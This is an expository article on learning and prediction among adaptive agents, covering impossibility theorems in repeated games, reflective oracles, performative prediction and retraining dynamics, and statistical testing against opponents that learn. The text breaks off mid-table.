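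This version covers players who don't look ahead, a case James Jordan had analysed in 1993. Patient players are harder to analyse because they might settle into conditional patterns, such as threats, that need no randomness and that the other player could learn. Foster and Young rule this out using the fact that one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Either player can secure an expected gain of roughly zero by tossing a fair coin from now on, so if both are predicting well, neither can expect to gain much. But if A were about to play one side almost for certain, B could almost certainly win that round and toss a fair coin afterwards, for a larger expected gain than this limit allows. Both players must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact indifference, which they show still has probability zero.

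For the general theorem they need a definition of learning to predict. Let p_t be a player's forecast of the probability that the opponent plays heads in round t, and let q_t be the probability with which the opponent really chooses heads. The player learns to predict if

(1/T) × Σ (p_t − q_t)² → 0

as the number of rounds, T, grows. In words, the average squared error goes to zero. This is a lenient test. A forecast of 50% for a fair coin counts as perfect, and the player may go on making bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

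The theorem applies to two-player games with finitely many actions, where one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action. Each payoff includes a small random amount drawn before play begins. For almost every draw, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not settle close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any prior beliefs, any learning rule based on observed actions, and any degree of foresight, as long as players give the future less weight than the present. Foster and Young extend the result to all finite games with normally distributed payoff errors, but show only that failure has a positive probability in those games.

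This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's result, but it means that in these games, for almost all payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot both have the beliefs that their result requires.

The argument depends heavily on the players being perfectly rational. When c is 3.01, tails is better than heads by only 0.005. A player who ignored such a small difference could toss a coin, and the other player could then learn the odds.

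Foster and Young also stress that their result is limited to prediction by the players. An outside observer may still find regularities in average play. The rule in the table, playing a best response to the other side's past frequencies, is essentially what game theorists call fictitious play. In games like matching pennies, its long-run frequencies converge to the equilibrium. With these prizes, an observer could correctly predict that B would play heads in 45% of rounds in the long run.

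A's own estimate converges to 45% as well, but this hardly helps A. B's real probability of heads is 0 or 1 in each round, so A's average squared error settles at

0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.2475

Guessing 50% every time would give 0.25. An observer who noticed the runs could do much better by guessing that B will repeat the previous move, which is right in seven of the nine rounds in the table that have a previous move. But if A acted on this pattern, A's moves would change, and B's could then change too, because B chooses by looking at A's moves.

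### Partners who are willing to cooperate

Matching pennies is a contest, which may be why its players are hard to predict. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who have a common goal. Each chooses one of N actions, and Alice earns 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Alice knows the payoffs, so she only has to learn how Bob behaves.

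Loftin and Oliehoek measure Alice's performance by "adaptive regret", the average payoff she would have earned by always playing the best single action from the start, minus the average she actually earns. This measure includes how Bob would have responded to that action, whereas ordinary regret treats his actions as fixed.

Some partners are impossible to learn to cooperate with for trivial reasons. Bob might insist on a particular first move and refuse to cooperate ever again if Alice gets it wrong. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude this case by requiring Bob to be "open-ended", which means that whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to an action permanently, her long-run average payoff is the same as if she had played it from the beginning.

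But Bob may adapt slowly. Suppose he uses fictitious play and Alice has chosen action 1 for 1,000 rounds. If she now tries action 2, he needs more than 1,000 further rounds to follow her. In a trial of 500 rounds, action 2 would look worthless, although it would eventually give her a payoff of 1 in every round. Earlier algorithms with guarantees against adaptive partners assume that a trial becomes reliable after a fixed or slowly growing number of rounds. Fictitious play, one of the simplest learning rules, violates this assumption. Tests against adaptive opponents face a similar difficulty.

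The theorem is that for any N of at least 3, and any learning algorithm that Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her adaptive regret is at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With three actions, this lower limit is only about 0.06. With ten it is 0.32, and as N grows it approaches one half.

The proof constructs a different Bob for each kind of Alice. If she always settles on one action eventually, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he copies her only if she plays the action she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise continues at random. With ten actions, she will probably earn 0.1 per round forever when she could have earned 1. If she never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action and plays at random for at least that long. After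 that, he would copy any action she stayed with, but she nearly always switches first. If she might do either, the proof uses whichever Bob is worse for her, which gives the weaker limit in the theorem.

Bob's strategy depends on Alice's algorithm, so the theorem does not describe a single partner with whom nobody could learn to cooperate. Loftin and Oliehoek also point out that if Alice's algorithm leaves it to chance whether she ever stops exploring, there may be no computer program that can carry out Bob's strategy, because it would have to work out whether she will stop. They leave open whether some program could guarantee zero regret against every open-ended partner that is also a program. However, the three earlier algorithms they examine never stop exploring, and a program can carry out the strategy Bob uses to defeat such an algorithm.

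### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. A perfect predictor would also have to handle a program that looks up the prediction of its own action and then does the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, avoids both problems by using a hypothetical device.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may consult the oracle, even about its own behaviour. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

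The contrary program queries an oracle on whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle exists that is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

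Leike and colleagues used the reflective oracle to find a large class of policies with a grain of truth. The class contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable policies and the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole class. Their 2016 paper did not fully prove that Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion follows. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, supplied the proof. Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle and know that they are playing matching pennies converge to an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. If they care little about the future, they end up choosing at random, with a probability of about one half for heads.

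Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class does not satisfy purity. One of its policies goes through a list of all programs, using the oracle in round t to find what program number t would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each one eventually picks an action that this policy avoids. Foster and Young's argument also fails here, because it needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, and the class contains only as many policies as there are programs. The oracle also influences the exact values that players assign to their options, which can make two options exactly equal.

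Players who also have to learn the rules of the game can still play badly. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies who don't know what game they are in. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But each player starts out believing that any departure from its routine will very probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever tries anything else.

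Thompson sampling solves this in theory. Each player picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes players experiment enough that each player's policy becomes close to a best response with probability approaching 1. *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the work significant progress but notes that Thompson sampling loses a lot of reward before it converges.

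None of this provides a usable predictor, because no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can at best produce a series of guesses that approaches one, without ever being able to tell how close the latest guess is. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", although they hope that the approximations will lead to practical methods. The players must also share the same oracle, and there are many reflective oracles, which can differ in how they treat programs that never give an answer. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify assuming a shared oracle, and tentatively suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. Two rival firms, or two strangers at a junction, have no obvious way to ensure that they share one.

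### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google and other institutions, also builds on reflective oracles. A standard Bayesian agent predicts its surroundings and treats its own actions as free choices. The agents in this paper instead have beliefs about whole "universes" that contain the agent itself, so they predict their own next action along with everything else.

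An agent's own behaviour can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of an AI model play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because neither copy's choice can cause the other's. An agent that models itself as part of the world notices that its copy is working through the same problem and will probably reach the same answer. Cooperating is then good evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so the agent expects a higher payoff from cooperating. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is a rational way to choose. The prediction that the copy will make the same choice is much less controversial, and it could matter in practice when many AI agents run on the same underlying model.

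An agent's predictions converge to the truth, even in an environment that keeps changing, if the true universe is among those it considers possible. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. An agent in this equilibrium can still hold false beliefs about what would happen if it took actions it never takes.

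The agents start by giving some probability to every computable universe, to make sure that the true one is included, and they give more to universes that a shorter program can describe. No computer can do this calculation exactly, and the agents also need a reflective oracle. The paper calls them "idealized agents". They could serve as a standard for judging real systems. The same Google group has also run training experiments with real neural networks.

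### What the theorems imply for limited agents

These theorems are about perfectly rational players and infinitely long games, which partly limits how well they apply to real agents, who have finite memories, make small mistakes and eventually stop playing. Foster and Young's players react to differences that no person would notice. Loftin and Oliehoek's Bob knows Alice's algorithm in full and is designed only to defeat it, which a real partner who wanted to cooperate would have no reason to do. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts only when he expects adapting to beat any fixed strategy, or that he reasons only a limited number of steps ahead. They have not yet shown that any algorithm succeeds under these assumptions.

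There are also positive results for simple agents. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, describes several learning rules that lead to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game if all players use them, even if the players don't know each other's payoffs. The rules have to randomise to succeed in every game.

However, requiring everyone to use them is a serious restriction. Schipper proves that players have no incentive to keep to any such rule, because a player who knows the other is learning can do better by teaching. Suppose a supplier can send good or shoddy products, and a customer can place a large or small order.

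| Supplier sends | Small order: supplier, customer | Large order: supplier, customer |
|---|---|---|
| Shoddy goods | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Good goods | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Shoddy goods earn the supplier more whatever the customer orders, so the equilibrium is shoddy goods and small orders, and the supplier earns 2. If the customer is learning, the supplier can instead send good products every time and earn 3 once the customer switches to large orders. A forecast that both would learn to play the equilibrium would be wrong about both. But agents can be predictable without reaching an equilibrium. Here the outcome is steady, so anyone who watched for a while could predict it.

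Limits on the agent do not help much if the predictor has limits too. If two players have two possible actions each, a round has four possible outcomes. A partner who remembers only the last 20 rounds could then be in any of 4²⁰ situations, or about a trillion, and could respond differently in each. At one round per second, seeing them all once would take about 35,000 years. Loftin and Oliehoek make the same point about Alice, whose own limits may prevent her from learning Bob in time even if his limits make him learnable in principle. In practice she has to guess which few features of the past he responds to, and the theorems do not show how good that guess will be.

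The objection is most convincing when one side is much more capable than the other. Foster and Young prove that at least one player fails to predict, but not necessarily both. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is predicting. If A knew the rule that B follows in the table, A could work out each of B's moves in advance and win every round, while B kept treating A's moves as flips of a biased coin and adjusting its estimate of the bias. That would last until B had lost enough rounds to abandon the coin model and begin to model A as an agent.

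## Predictions that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, because people react to the forecast. Ludwig von Mises gives an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they try to sell before December, and the boom ends early. This forecast is self-defeating, but others are self-fulfilling. If depositors hear that their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail.

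The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts make economic forecasting impossible. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, which would need correcting again, endlessly. The Lucas critique is a later, similar argument about reactions to policies.

### A forecast that comes true after publication

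In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when publishing it changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing in their 2023 survey of the modern field, *Performative Prediction*.

Even if publishing an election forecast changes how people vote, at least one possible forecast will come true, provided that the result varies continuously with the forecast. This can be shown on a square graph. The horizontal axis is the share of the vote that the forecast gives a candidate, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the share that the candidate gets once people have read the forecast. The results for all possible forecasts form an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge. That line must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where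 forecast and result are equal.

The proof requires that people react continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. It doesn't require that repeated corrections to the forecast settle on one value, though they can. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and loses a quarter of a point for every additional point in the forecast because some supporters don't vote. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 57.5%. Publishing 57.5% would produce about 58.1%, and further corrections approach 58%, a forecast that comes true when published.

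If each additional point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points instead, a forecast of 60% produces 45%, a forecast of 45% produces 67.5%, and the corrections keep getting larger. A forecast of 54% would still come true. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about corrections that converge, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a misunderstanding.

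But the forecaster can go straight to 54% only by knowing the whole line, including how far people will believe the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, even well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

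Voters can also move towards the forecast. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, and found no sign of sympathy votes for parties that were losing. If this bandwagon effect is strong enough, the line can cross the diagonal several times, and the forecast at each crossing would come true.

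### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person or item, and its owner usually retrains it when the data change. In an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) built a theory of what happens when the model itself causes the change.

Their main device is the distribution map. For each model the owner might use, it gives the distribution of data that would result from using it. The owner doesn't know this map and sees only the data that result from using the current model. The owner retrains by fitting a new model to those data, putting it into use, collecting the new data, and repeating.

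A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, has the smallest error on the data it produces. The owner can test for stability by comparing all models on the data that the current model produced. Finding the best model would require comparing each model on its own data, which don't exist until someone uses that model.

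Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics describes a film service where half the films are appealing and half are not. When the forecast has no effect, viewers finish 70% of the appealing films they start and 30% of the others. The model forecasts a completion rate of 50% + θ for an appealing film and 50% − θ for an unappealing one. The service promotes films according to the forecast, which raises the actual rate for appealing films by 0.2 × θ and lowers it for the others by the same amount.

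| Model | Forecast, appealing films | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the model from the first row to the second, where its forecasts are exactly right. The best model is overconfident by more than six percentage points but has a smaller error than the retrained model, because extreme forecasts make viewers' behaviour more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

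Training a predictor to minimise its error can therefore reward false forecasts. According to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about AI systems that answer questions, such a system gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, find that if training ignores the influence of the system's own predictions, it leads towards forecasts that come true, like those in the second row.

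### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The shift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

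The other two quantities describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best fit, so retraining on shifted data moves the model less. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change, so a small shift in the data can move the best fit a long way if β is large.

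Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. For a model that predicts a single number and minimises squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means the outcome has to move by less than the forecast does. In the election example, the corrections settle when the outcome moves by 0.25 points for each point the forecast moves, but not when it moves by 1.5 points.

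The proof also needs all of its assumptions. Suppose the loss is the prediction times the outcome, with predictions between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a thousandth of the last prediction. This loss has no curvature. If the outcome is even slightly positive, the best prediction is −1. That makes the outcome slightly negative, so the next prediction is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even though the model has almost no influence on the outcome.

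When a model influences its data only weakly and the loss is strongly convex, retraining also ends close to the best model, even if the model's owner never compares models on the data each one produces. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every best one, where ε measures the strength of the influence and γ measures the strong convexity of the loss.

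### Retraining when the influence is strong

Many real systems probably violate the condition. A video platform displays the videos that it expects people to watch, so its predictions may affect watch time more than the videos' quality does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case with a simple equation:

average watch time = strength × quality + feedback × prediction

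Quality here means anything about the video that affects watch time and doesn't depend on the model. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty times the square of the prediction, so each new prediction is the latest watch time divided by (1 + penalty).

The table follows one video with quality 1 and strength 1, starting from a prediction of 0.

| Round | Feedback 0.5 | Feedback 1.5 | Feedback 1.5, penalty 1 | Feedback −0.5 | Feedback −1.5 |
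|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 1.37 | 0.63 | −1.63 |
| Long run | 2 | grows without limit | 2 | 0.67 | swings ever more widely |

With feedback of 0.5, the prediction tends to 2, and a prediction of 2 produces a watch time of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With feedback of 1.5, each increase in the prediction raises watch time by more than that increase, so retraining never catches up. Feedback is negative when a prediction partly defeats itself, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends too many drivers down it. Retraining then overshoots in alternating directions and settles only if the overshoots shrink. In general, retraining settles if the size of the feedback, positive or negative, is less than 1 + penalty.

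Machine-learning engineers normally add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt uses it to damp the feedback. The prediction then settles, but at the wrong value. In the third column, it settles at 2 while people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. In this model, the outcome is always (1 + penalty) times the settled prediction.

Doubling the forecast doesn't help, because a prediction of 4 would produce a watch time of 7. The only prediction that would come true is −2, but watch time can't be negative. This doesn't contradict the 1954 theorem, which requires outcomes to have a limit. If the video is 10 minutes long, watch time can't exceed 10, and retraining without a penalty raises the prediction until it reaches 10 and stays there. The prediction is then correct, but it is the same for every video of that length with any positive quality.

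With the penalty, the videos stay in order of quality. A video of quality 2 settles at a prediction of 4, twice the prediction for the video of quality 1. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers how items compare, though the absolute numbers may be off. He also proves that if a platform only needs a ranking, rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round works however strong the positive feedback is.

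In one of Hardt's examples, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's own ranking and 10% on quality. If feedback is 0.9 and strength is 0.1, the prediction settles at exactly the item's quality without any penalty. Each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, so removing 90% of the original error takes 22 rounds.

The ranking is only safe if feedback is the same for every item. Hardt's formula for the settled prediction is

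strength × quality / (1 + penalty − feedback)

With a penalty of 1 and a strength of 1, a video with quality 1 and feedback 1.5 settles at 2, while a video with quality 2 and feedback 0.5 settles at 1.33. The worse video settles higher because viewers respond more to its promotion. Thumbnails and titles could easily create such differences, so the assumption of equal feedback is strong. The basic equation also assumes unlimited data and a straight-line response, although Hardt extends it to some curved responses when the loss has a matching form.

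### Effects that vary over time

Hardt also lets quality and feedback change from round to round. If the size of the feedback stays at least a fixed margin below 1 + penalty, the starting prediction's influence fades to zero, even if quality and feedback keep changing. If quality and feedback approach fixed values, so does the prediction. If they repeat in a cycle, the prediction approaches a cycle too. If they change arbitrarily, there may be no single stable prediction.

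Retraining can therefore follow a drifting target, but it lags. Suppose quality rises by 0.1 every round. With no feedback and no penalty, each prediction ends up 0.1 too low, because it is based on the previous round's data. With feedback of 0.5, the shortfall is 0.2.

Changes over time also make it harder to measure the feedback. When quality and feedback are constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure it. If the predictions go 0, 1, 1.5, the second step is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5, and the owner can move directly to the stable prediction of 2. This works even when the sequence diverges, as in 0, 1, 2.5. But 0, 1, 1.5 could equally have come from a platform with no feedback, where quality was 1 in the first round and 1.5 in the second. The owner can't distinguish the two cases from these records, just as driver A, who merged exactly once a week, could not tell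 whether driver B was reacting or drifting.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. The real text acts as the stable signal. If each round's data are 10% fresh real text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add to the pool in the same proportions, each new batch of real text makes up a smaller share of the pool. Eventually, cutting the gap by a factor of ten takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

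These figures assume that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so a model trained only on its own output would never change. Real models learn from finite samples, and other researchers have found that such models can lose parts of the original distribution when repeatedly trained on generated text. Hardt's result explains why some fresh data helps, but it doesn't account for this loss, which is one of the main reasons for concern.

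### Mixtures of models

All these results assume that people respond smoothly to predictions, but many institutions act on thresholds, which make responses jump. Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and that a certain kind of pupil graduates with tutoring and drops out without it. If the model predicts 100% for these pupils, they get no tutoring and drop out. The retrained model predicts 0%, so the next pupils get tutoring and graduate, and the model goes back to predicting 100%. No prediction is stable, because any prediction below 50% leads to all of these pupils graduating, and any prediction of 50% or more leads to none of them graduating.

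*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a way around this without assuming anything about how people respond. The owner keeps every model from a long run of training and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture counts as stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the data the mixture produces.

The mixture of models provably becomes stable if the training method has "no regret", which means that, over time, its average error approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever the data. Common methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, have this property when the loss is convex. The proof works because a no-regret guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model, and people who react to predictions can't make the data harder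 to predict than such an opponent could.

In the school example, a suitable method is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest. The predictions are then 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, and they approach 50%. About half the pupils fall below the threshold and graduate.

The result matters because the alternative, a single stable model, can be extremely hard to compute when a model's influence is strong, even if people respond smoothly, according to other work that Farina and Perdomo cite. Their theorem also covers several forecasters at once, such as competing navigation apps, and people who react to the whole history of models. But it assumes that the possible errors are bounded, which excludes runaway predictions like those in the second column of the watch-time table.

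But the guarantee is weaker than "stable" may suggest. In the long run, each prediction in the school example is off by about 50 percentage points, although anyone who knew about the threshold could say exactly who would graduate. The model that is best for the pupils predicts a 0% chance of graduating for all of them, so they all get tutoring and graduate, which makes every prediction as wrong as possible.

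### When people change to fit the model

A stable model fits the data well, but possibly because people have changed to fit the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data the owner sees never contradict the model. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) calls the result "self-validating lock-in" and gives the example of a navigation system that looks good because its owners judge it by traffic it has shaped.

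*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) makes the objection precise, but first proves an optimistic result. When predictions affect outcomes but not the other facts about people, there is always an efficient way to find calibrated predictions, however abruptly people respond. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 30% of the cases given a 30% forecast. The predictor may have to randomise to handle abrupt responses. This result goes further than the 1954 theorem, which proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no practical way to find it.

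Perdomo then proves that calibrated predictions can be the worst ones available. Suppose, for example, that a bank always fails if the published chance of its survival is 40% or less, because depositors panic, and always survives if the forecast is 60% or more. In between, its real chance of survival rises steadily from 0 to 100%. Only forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% match the chance of survival they produce. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the banks that receive it survive. But it doesn't distinguish the banks that survive from those that fail, and its average squared error of 0.25 is the largest of any forecast.

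The forecasts of 0% and 100% are both stable and have no error, yet one destroys the bank and the other saves it. Finding the most accurate model would therefore not fully answer the objection. The loss would also have to include what happens to the bank. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) similarly concludes that retraining a model until it settles may not achieve what the model was for.

The objection is much weaker when a model has little influence, because stable and best models are then close together and people behave much as they would have anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of influence called performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms offering identical services have none. A weather app with many rivals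 can probably treat a stable model as accurate, but a dominant video platform has less reason to do so.

To measure its influence, a platform has to vary its predictions, for instance by promoting a few randomly chosen videos more than its model recommends. It can then build the measured reaction into the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests this for traffic apps, which could predict how drivers will respond to a forecast before publishing it. Such a model may also go out of date if drivers learn that the app is allowing for their response and start choosing the road it doesn't recommend.

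## Testing an agent that learns from the tests

People usually check whether a prediction about an agent still holds by testing the agent again, but an agent that learns can also learn from the test. Libratus, a poker program, beat professional players in a 120,000-hand match. Between sessions, it computed new responses to the bet sizes they had used most. A professional could only find out whether an unusual bet still worked by using it, and using it made Libratus more likely to compute a response to it.

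*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) works out how many trials a tester needs in this situation and when no number is enough.

### The stone game

Lyu and Xu illustrate the problem with a simple game. A pile starts with eight stones. Two players alternately remove one or two of them, and the player who takes the last one wins. The opponent goes first and takes two. That leaves six, which loses against perfect play, because a player who always leaves a multiple of three wins. The tester can therefore win only if the opponent makes a mistake, and has two strategies for provoking one:

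- Take two stones, leaving four. The opponent should take one. If it takes two, the tester takes the last two and wins.
- Take one stone, leaving five. The opponent should take two. If it takes one, the tester takes one as well, leaving three, and wins.

Resetting the board after each game does not erase what the opponent has learned. Each time the opponent faces a position, it becomes less likely to repeat its mistake there.

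Suppose the opponent starts with a 90% chance of making a mistake when four stones are left, and each game that reaches this position multiplies that chance by 0.99. The table shows what happens if the tester keeps leaving four stones.

| Games played | Average win rate so far | Typical random error in that rate | Chance of winning the next game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85% | 10 points | 80% |
| 30 | 78% | 7 points | 67% |
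| 60 | 68% | 6 points | 49% |

More games reduce the random error, so the record measures the past more precisely. But the gap between the record and the next game grows from 5 points to 19. A tester who knew the factor of 0.99 could correct for this, but Lyu and Xu's tester doesn't know how the opponent learns.

### Validity and success

In the general version, the tester has one or more strategies and tries them in practice games. The tester decides when to stop practising, then either selects a strategy for the next game or abstains. A strategy's value is its probability of winning the next game, and the strategy meets the target if that value is at least q.

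A testing procedure is valid if the probability that it selects a strategy whose value has fallen below q is at most ε, the tolerated error. It is successful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it selects a strategy that meets the target within N practice games. A procedure that always abstains is valid but never successful.

Nobody can guarantee success against an opponent that fixes every weakness at once, so Lyu and Xu require success only when some strategy's value starts at least a margin Δ above the target and no strategy's value falls by more than λ per game. They require validity against a much wider range of opponents, including ones that change abruptly. For validity, they assume only that once a strategy's value has dropped below the target, it stays at or below the target for as long as the tester keeps using that strategy. It may recover while the tester is using a different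 one.

These aims differ from those of most research on learning against adaptive opponents, which scores past play. One common score, policy regret, compares a player's total reward with what the best single strategy would have earned from the start. The adaptive regret that Loftin and Oliehoek used to score Alice makes the same comparison. But a tester with only one strategy always has zero regret, because there was nothing else to play. In the table, that tester has zero regret after 60 games, even though the strategy now loses more often than it wins. Lyu and Xu ignore the practice games and score only the next one.

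### Two opponents with the same record

Suppose the target is 0.8 and the tolerated error is 0.05. A steady opponent keeps the strategy's value at 0.9 forever, while a switching opponent keeps it at 0.9 for the first 50 games and then lowers it to 0.5.

The first 50 results have the same probabilities against the steady opponent and the switching one. A procedure is therefore equally likely to select the strategy right after game 50 against either opponent, but against the switching one the selection is wrong. A valid procedure must keep that probability to 0.05 or less. Game 51 would provide some evidence of the drop, but the opponent could change again after that game. For any number of games, there is a switching opponent that changes right after the last one.

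In ordinary statistics, a tester who collects enough evidence can eventually decide with confidence. Here the evidence always comes from before the opponent's latest chance to change, so no amount of it justifies selecting the strategy immediately. The tester can only spread the probability of selecting it over many games. If that probability is at most 0.05 after any single game, the tester needs at least 19 games to reach a total of 0.95.

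The luck of wins and losses doesn't provide this spread if the opponent knows the tester's rule. For example, a tester who stops at the 40th win can't know in advance which game that will be. But the opponent also sees the 40th win, and it can lower the value just before the next game, so that every selection is wrong.

Lyu and Xu prove that any rule that stops on the basis of results alone fails in this way. Until the rule stops, an opponent that waits for that moment looks the same as a steady one. A valid rule can select at most 5% of the time when facing the waiting opponent, so it also selects at most 5% of the time when facing the steady one, but success requires 95%. Stopping at a foreseeable moment and then tossing a coin to decide whether to select doesn't help, because the opponent only needs to know when practice ends.

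The tester therefore has to base the stopping time on a random number that the opponent never sees. This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for Foster and Young's rational players, who had to be exactly indifferent between two moves.

### How SPAR gathers evidence

Lyu and Xu's procedure for a single strategy is the Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule, or SPAR. It works like a gambler who bets on the strategy and regularly puts winnings aside. With a target of 0.8 and a tolerated error of 0.05, the tester could run it as follows:

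1. Draw a secret threshold at random between 0 and 1, and start with a stake of 0.04 and no savings.
2. After a win, multiply the stake by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. After a loss, multiply it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. These factors measure how much better a win rate of 0.9 explains the result than a win rate of 0.8 does.
3. If the stake is now above 0.04, move the excess into savings.
4. Stop and select the strategy once the savings reach the secret threshold. If the budget of games runs out first, abstain.

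The first two games are wins, and each adds 0.005 to savings. A loss then halves the stake to 0.02, and the tester needs six wins in a row before saving any more. A strategy that wins nine games in ten recovers from its losses often enough for the savings to keep growing.

Because every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the tester has a 30% chance of having stopped by the time its savings reach 0.3. The bet is fair when the value is exactly 0.8 and unfavourable when it is lower, so after the value drops below this target, the savings can grow on average by at most the remaining stake, which is no more than 0.04. The last game before the drop can add another 0.005. The chance of a wrong selection is therefore at most 0.045, no matter when the opponent chooses to change.

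The argument works only if repairs last. If an opponent could alternate the value between 0.99 and 0.79, the tester would win 89% of games and the savings would grow quickly, but about half of the possible stopping points would be bad.

### The number of trials

Leaving out constants, the number of practice games that a single strategy needs is

q(1 − q) / (ε × Δ²)

If the tester could assume that the opponent never changes, it would be

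q(1 − q) × ln(1/ε) / Δ²

The margin must also last until testing ends, so λ can be at most Δ divided by the first number. The table applies these formulas to a target of 0.8.

| Margin | Tolerated error | Trials needed | Trials if the opponent can't change | Largest fall per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
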